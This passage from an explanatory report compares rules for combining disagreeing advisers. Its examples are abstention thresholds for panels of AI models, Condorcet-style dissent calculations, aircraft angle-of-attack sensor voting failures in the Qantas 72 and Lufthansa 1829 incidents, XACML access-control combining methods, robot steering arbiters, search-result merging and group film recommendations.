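A quota forces a choice between accepting and rejecting, but a hospital can also ask a doctor to decide. Wang and colleagues propose a rule for when to ask. Each model gives a probability for every answer, and the system averages them. Using questions with known answers, it then finds the highest cut-off that the right answer still clears in 95% of cases. For a new question, if exactly one answer is above the cut-off, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person.

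If new questions resemble the old ones, the right answer is on the list at least 95% of the time. When the list has only one answer, that answer may be right less often. The guarantee applies to a fixed round of the discussion and doesn't cover discussions that stop as soon as the list has one answer.

In the final round, the models agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 586 questions, and the rule withheld action on 81.9% of them. The models still gave some probability to other answers, and a count of votes discards those probabilities. Simpler rules, such as acting only when the top answer's average probability is high enough, caught about as many of these mistakes, but they lack the more elaborate method's guarantee and the shortlist it gives the doctor. Neither approach can catch a mistake that all the models make with full confidence.

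### Why a good panel often disagrees

Doctors may take disagreement among AI advisers as a sign that something has gone wrong. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often it would occur in an ideal panel, whose members are independent and equally accurate. They define visible dissent as a split with at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but visible dissent occurs in 61%.

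Both probabilities approach certainty as the panel grows, but at different speeds. Let *p* be each adviser's accuracy and *q* = 1 − *p*.

1. The panel avoids visible dissent mainly when all or all but one of its members are right. Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of this by roughly *p*.
2. A wrong majority in a large panel usually comes from a nearly even split. Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of this by roughly 2√(*pq*).
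3. Visible dissent approaches certainty faster if *p* is less than 2√(*pq*). Squaring both sides and dividing by *p* gives *p* < 4*q*, which means *p* < 0.8.

For advisers who are right less than 80% of the time, visible dissent therefore becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This happens at 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time, at 14 if 70% and at 32 if 75%. It never happens if each is right at least 80% of the time. The two events can occur together, and a divided panel usually has a correct majority.

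A close vote is still a reason for some doubt. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Sasahara and colleagues suspect that people may trust divided panels less than they should. They have not tested this, and people are right to trust an 8-to-6 vote less than a 13-to-1 vote.

The calculation can also show that judges are not independent. Kohli's nine judges were right about 67% of the time on MNLI. If they had been independent and all questions equally hard, all nine would have been right on about 3% of the questions, but they were all right on 29%. Some of that excess comes from easy questions, but the judges were also unanimous on 29 questions they got wrong, which should almost never happen with independent judges. A panel that agrees much more often than its members' accuracy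 would predict deserves more suspicion than one that regularly splits.

### Questions without an answer key

Every experiment in this section grades the panel against answers the researchers treat as correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such tests leave out collective decisions in which no option is objectively right. If the hospital's programs rank treatments by survival, comfort and cost, no answer key can show which treatment should have won. The voting rules performed almost equally well on MMLU, but that is no evidence that they would treat the three aims alike. The HELM results suggest they would not, since cycles became much more common when speed and length counted alongside accuracy.

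Even the language tests hide some disagreement of this kind. When 55 annotators read a sentence one way and 45 another, the answer key marks the first reading as correct and the second as a mistake. A panel that always reproduced the majority reading would score perfectly, even on sentences that nearly half the annotators read differently.

The effective number of votes is also not meaningful when votes express preferences. Two patients who want the same thing should count as two votes, however similar their reasons, although two programs with the same error should count for less than two because the second adds little evidence. In a vote about values, a developer who gave correlated voters less weight to improve accuracy would be reducing people's influence because they agree with each other.

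Shared values are harder to detect than shared errors. If nine models all gave too much weight to extending life and too little to comfort, they would agree with one another, and no test with known answers would reveal the problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest a benchmark that measures how well a decision represents the preferences behind it. For the hospital, that would mean asking patients how they weigh survival against comfort and comparing their answers with the panel's choices.

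## Voting, veto and priority rules in working systems

Aircraft, access-control software, robots and search engines all have to settle disagreements between advisers, and their designers have chosen quite different rules. Long use shows that a rule is workable, but not that it is the best one available, because designers rarely compare two rules on the same cases. Accident reports are more informative than most evidence from working systems, since investigators reconstruct what each adviser reported and what decision the rule produced.

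### The middle of three readings

Large aircraft carry several copies of their important sensors and computers, and software has to turn the copies' outputs into one value. NASA (1987) calls the algorithms that do this "voters". Plurality voting would be useless here, because two healthy sensors almost never give exactly the same number. One common solution is to take the middle value. Yeh (2007) proposes this for the commands of an aircraft's flight computers in *Methods and apparatus for implementing mid-value selection functions*.

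Suppose three computers command a control surface to move by 2.0°, 2.1° and 14°. As with the recommended doses earlier, the outlier distorts the average, which is about 6°, but not the middle value, 2.1°. If two of the three outputs are sound, the middle value always lies within the range of those two, whatever the third is, so the software doesn't have to work out which computer is faulty.

According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, the Space Shuttle's designers originally planned for the software to discard any input that differed too much from the others, then take the middle of three good inputs or the average of two. This proved complicated because the programmers first had to make sure that the inputs came from the same moment and had arrived intact, and the software had to handle four, three, two or even one of them. Even two working sensors can disagree if the aircraft moves between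 their readings. A 1987 NASA report accordingly found that computers running on separate clocks need more complex voters.

### One faulty unit out of three

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight computers suddenly pitched the nose down. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, and most of the injured who were not wearing seat belts had hit the ceiling. The cause was how the computers combined three values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down to prevent a stall.

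*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains the rule. The computers checked the three values against one another and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two suddenly differed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. On this flight, unit 1 began to send brief false values marked as valid, probably because its processor attached the number for one measurement to the label of another. The rule could not handle repeated false values 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers accepted one of them.

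Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout, so a middle-value rule would have ignored every false value from unit 1. This doesn't show that the rule is better overall, because the Airbus rule had failed in this way only once in more than 28 million flight hours, and nobody knows how the middle value would have done on the same flights. Airbus kept the average of units 1 and 2 in its revised software. According to the ATSB, it dropped the stored value and added checks, including one for sensors whose readings oscillate.

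### When the faulty sensors agree

Six years later, two frozen sensors made an Airbus A321 dive while the third sensor was working. Lufthansa flight 1829 left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German air accident investigators, gives the sequence:

1. About eight minutes after take-off, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze at roughly 4.5°. This was a plausible reading, so nothing happened at first.
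2. The angle at which the anti-stall protection starts falls as an aircraft flies faster. By 08:03:52 it was 4.2°, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection took over and pushed the nose down.
3. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute, until the commander stopped it by pulling the sidestick all the way back.
4. At 08:04:54, the computers rejected the data from sensor 3, the only sound one, because it differed too much from the other two.

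The computers rejected sensor 3, the sound one, 62 seconds after the dive began, so the frozen sensors did not cause the dive by outvoting it. Sensor 3 had no influence on the calculation before then, because the computers used all three values to check for faults but only sensors 1 and 2 to fly the aircraft, as long as neither had failed the check. The design therefore combined a vote with a priority rule, and both failed.

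The check compared each sensor's reading with the average of all three and rejected any that was too far away. When two of three readings are equal, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are. The two frozen sensors gave the same reading, so the check was bound to reject the working one first. For example, if the frozen sensors both read 4.5° and the working one reads 1.5°, the average is 3.5°, which is 1° from the frozen readings and 2° from the working one.

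Taking the middle value would hardly have helped. The two sensors had frozen at 4.2° and 4.6°, so with a lower reading from the working sensor, the middle value would have been 4.2°. The protection started at exactly that angle, and its threshold fell further as the aircraft sped up.

The rejection also misled the people looking for the fault. An onboard fault message named sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off the air data unit connected to it. The crew did so, saw no change and switched it on again. After reviewing the readings, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off air data unit 2, which put the flight controls into a mode without the anti-stall protection. The commander, who had been holding the sidestick back for most of an hour, could then let go.

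The same fault had already contributed to a fatal accident. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French investigator BEA, records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet and stayed fixed for the rest of the flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without properly covering the sensors, and water had entered them and then frozen.

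The crew slowed the aircraft deliberately to check that the anti-stall protection worked. The frozen sensors still showed the small angles of level cruise, so the protection never started. One part of the system still used the correct reading from sensor 3 and set off a stall warning, but the crew didn't recover. The voting logic was only one of the causes. The crew carried out the check at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual required at least 10,000, and the captain never reset the horizontal stabiliser, which was trimmed fully nose-up.

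The frozen sensors failed to show a real stall in 2008 and signalled a false one in 2014, so no fixed correction to their readings would have prevented both errors. Each aircraft had three sensors to protect against separate faults, but one rinse can disable two at once, just as models from different companies can make the same mistake. A fourth sensor of the same type might have frozen as well.

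After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus told crews to disable the protection by switching off two of the three air data units if the problem recurred. A later rule published by the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors and test the heating of others. Neither remedy relied on a better vote. A hospital could similarly check each program against its own past behaviour as well as against the other programs. A program that gives every patient the same score is probably broken, even if a second program gives the same scores.

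### Vetoes and priorities in access control

Access-control software decides whether someone may open a file. Several departments may write the rules, so one request can get conflicting answers. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for writing such rules, provides several ways to combine the answers. Under deny-overrides, one refusal is enough to deny the request, while under permit-overrides, one permission is enough to grant it. First-applicable uses the answer from the first rule in the list that covers the request.

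Suppose a nurse asks to read a patient's sealed psychiatric notes during an emergency, and three of the hospital's rules apply:

- Rule 1: ward staff may read the notes of patients on their ward. (Permit)
- Rule 2: nobody outside the psychiatric team may read sealed notes. (Deny)
- Rule 3: staff treating an emergency may read any notes. (Permit)

The table shows the result under each method. In the last column, the list of sealed notes is unavailable, so the software cannot evaluate Rule 2 and gets an error.

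| Method | All rules work | Rule 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | No decision |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, in the order 1, 2, 3 | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, in the order 2, 1, 3 | Deny | No decision |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |

None of the standard methods counts votes, so it makes no difference that two rules permit access and only one forbids it. This is sensible because the rules are not independent estimates of some fact. Someone wrote Rule 2 to make an exception to rules like Rule 1. Counting would also give extra votes to a department that wrote the same rule twice. The designers needed a way to say which rules are exceptions to which. They did not need a veto or a priority order to avoid a Condorcet cycle, because no cycle can occur with only two possible answers.

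Deny-overrides and permit-unless-deny both give Rule 2 a veto, and they agree whenever all the rules work. They differ in the last column, where Rule 2 fails. Deny-overrides then returns no decision, while permit-unless-deny counts the failure as permission and opens the notes. A hospital that gives a drug-safety program a veto must also choose what happens if the program crashes. The software can call a doctor or carry on as if the program had approved the drug, and the second is easy to program by accident.

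A product can differ slightly from the standard it follows. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who give the OASIS standard a formal logic, complain that rules described in English paragraphs lead to misinterpretation. For combining methods, the standard's 2017 edition avoids this by making its program code binding and its English text explanatory. Yet Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, the documentation of a commercial product, describes permit-overrides slightly differently. If one rule refuses access and another rule that can only refuse it fails with an error, the result is a refusal under the OASIS standard but no decision under the product's description.

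The standard provides opposite rules and lets each organisation choose one or write its own, so its adoption isn't evidence that any particular rule is best. In the nurse's case, deny-overrides protects the patient's privacy but may endanger the patient's life. Permit-overrides protects the patient's life but may compromise their privacy, and it would also allow access to the sealed notes under Rule 1 when there was no emergency. The hospital would do better to use first-applicable with the rules in the order 3, 2, 1, which would allow access to sealed notes only in an emergency.

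### Weights and layers in robots

A moving robot has to combine recommendations many times a second. In the 1990s, Julio Rosenblatt of Carnegie Mellon University built a system called DAMN (Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation), in which separate programs, called behaviours, vote on how to steer. Each behaviour gives every possible steering direction a score from −1 to 1. An arbiter multiplies the scores by the behaviours' weights, adds them up for each direction and picks the direction with the highest total.

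Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead and the robot's goal lies slightly to the right.

| Direction | Avoid obstacles (weight 0.7) | Reach the goal (weight 0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.40 |
| Gentle left | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Straight | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.55 |
| Gentle right | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Hard right | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

The robot turns hard right, which avoids the obstacle and takes it towards the goal. If each behaviour had output only its single best direction, the first might have output hard left and the second gentle right. Averaging those two commands would have sent the robot almost straight ahead, into the obstacle.

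In 1986, Rodney Brooks at MIT designed robots with layers of control, each of which can run without the ones above it. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander about, and a third sends it towards places it can see in the distance. A higher layer can temporarily replace a signal in a lower one, and the lower layer takes over again when the replacement ends. Higher layers have priority even over obstacle avoidance, so the wandering layer has to take obstacles into account before it replaces the lowest layer's command.

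In Brooks's design, a layer that replaces another's command discards the other layer's information about the remaining directions, such as that hard right was as safe as hard left. DAMN keeps this information, but its scores must mean the same for every behaviour, and the designer has to choose the weights. If enough other behaviours vote to go straight, their combined weight could outvote obstacle avoidance. Brooks's layers need no common scale, and the lower ones keep working if a higher one stops sending commands. Both designs controlled real robots, so their use alone doesn't show which is better.

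### Merging search results

Search engines rank the same web pages differently, so a service that uses several of them has to merge their lists. Cynthia Dwork, Ravi Kumar, Moni Naor and D. Sivakumar studied this problem in 2001, partly as a way to fight spam. A page designed to rank high on one engine may not rank high on the others, so a majority of engines might move it down the merged list.

Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees most with the lists, suited this purpose, but finding that ranking is provably hard computationally, even with four lists. A faster procedure starts with any merged list, such as the one from Borda's rule. It takes the pages in order and moves each one up past the page above it for as long as a majority of the engines prefers it to that page.

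In the earlier example of surgery and two versions of a drug, Borda's rule ranked the better version first, although three of the five advisers preferred surgery to it. The new procedure therefore moves surgery to the top.

The procedure also provides a guarantee against spam. Suppose that, for every good page and every spam page, a majority of the engines ranks the good page higher. Then the final list puts all the good pages above all the spam:

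1. If it did not, some spam page would be above some good page.
2. Somewhere between those two, a spam page would stand directly above a good one.
3. A majority prefers that good page, so the procedure would have moved it up. The list was therefore not final.

The guarantee fails if most of the engines rank a spam page too high, just as two frozen sensors outvote a third. Cycles are less of a problem, but they make the result depend on the starting list. In the hospital's original cycle, each option beats the one directly below it in both A > B > C and B > C > A, so the procedure leaves either list unchanged. Whoever chooses the starting list therefore also chooses the winner.

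The researchers' main numerical tests measured how closely the merged lists agreed with the engines' own lists. This is a fair test of a method for approximating Kemeny's rule, but it does not show whether people found what they were looking for, because a merged list can agree closely with several bad ones.

### Choosing for a group

In a search, some results are simply better for the person asking. A system that picks a film for several people has to combine preferences instead. Suppose it predicts these ratings out of 10:

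| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film X | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Film Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Averaging the ratings favours X. A rule based only on the least satisfied member, which designers call "least misery", favours Y. If it is Ann's birthday, the system might follow her ratings and choose X.

PolyLens, a film recommender that researchers at the University of Minnesota tested in 2001, used least misery because its designers expected small groups, in which one unhappy member can spoil the evening. The rule works less well for large groups, since almost every film has somebody who would hate it. Users valued the group recommendations in a field trial, but the trial didn't compare least misery with other rules, so it doesn't show whether another rule would have worked better.

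Judith Masthoff's experiments, published in 2004, bear more directly on the choice of rule. She showed people the ratings that three imaginary viewers had given to a set of television items, and asked which items the three should watch together. People's choices often resembled what averaging the ratings would give, but they also tried to be fair and to avoid items that one viewer would hate. Asking people is the right kind of test for a rule that combines preferences, but the participants were judging fairness as onlookers, and members of a real group may feel differently when they have to watch the items themselves.

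### Panels of language models

Designers of systems with several language-model agents have mostly chosen simple rules. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 such systems in 2024. Most commonly, one agent made the decision, called a "leader", "judge", "planner" or "critic", for example. Plurality voting was the next most common method. One system chose the option with the highest total value under a preset formula, and the rest made no collective decision or didn't specify how they made it. Every system that held a vote used plurality, so none used Borda's rule, ranked pairs or any other rule that needs full rankings.

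Zhao and colleagues' plurality category also includes systems that require more than half the votes, and even those that require unanimity, which gives every agent a veto. These rules can produce very different results when agents disagree. Some systems chose their rule for reasons other than accuracy. Agents that play the party game Werewolf vote by plurality because the game's rules require it, and one system used nine agents to imitate the US Supreme Court.

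Many of the single deciding agents that the survey calls dictators are not dictators in Arrow's sense. A judge that reads the other agents' answers first may change its own to match the majority, the most persuasive agent or the last answer it read. Nobody has written down the aggregation rule such a system uses, so nobody can check which of Arrow's conditions it breaks. The earlier experiment with false ballots suggests that this matters in practice, because some judges followed random ballots and made errors they would not have made alone.

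The survey covers research prototypes and is now two years old. A more recent example is llm-council, an open-source program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in late 2025. It sends a question to several companies' models, then has each model rank the anonymized answers. A "chairman" model reads the answers and rankings and writes the final reply. The program also shows each answer's average place in the rankings, which amounts to Borda's rule, but the chairman's reply does not have to follow it.

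This arrangement is attractive because a chairman can combine the good parts of several answers, whereas a vote can only pick one. Its popularity does not show that it gives better answers than a vote. llm-council keeps the rankings, so a user could test this on questions with known answers by comparing the chairman's reply with the answer that ranked highest on average. If the chairman did no better, the user could drop it and save the cost of the extra call.
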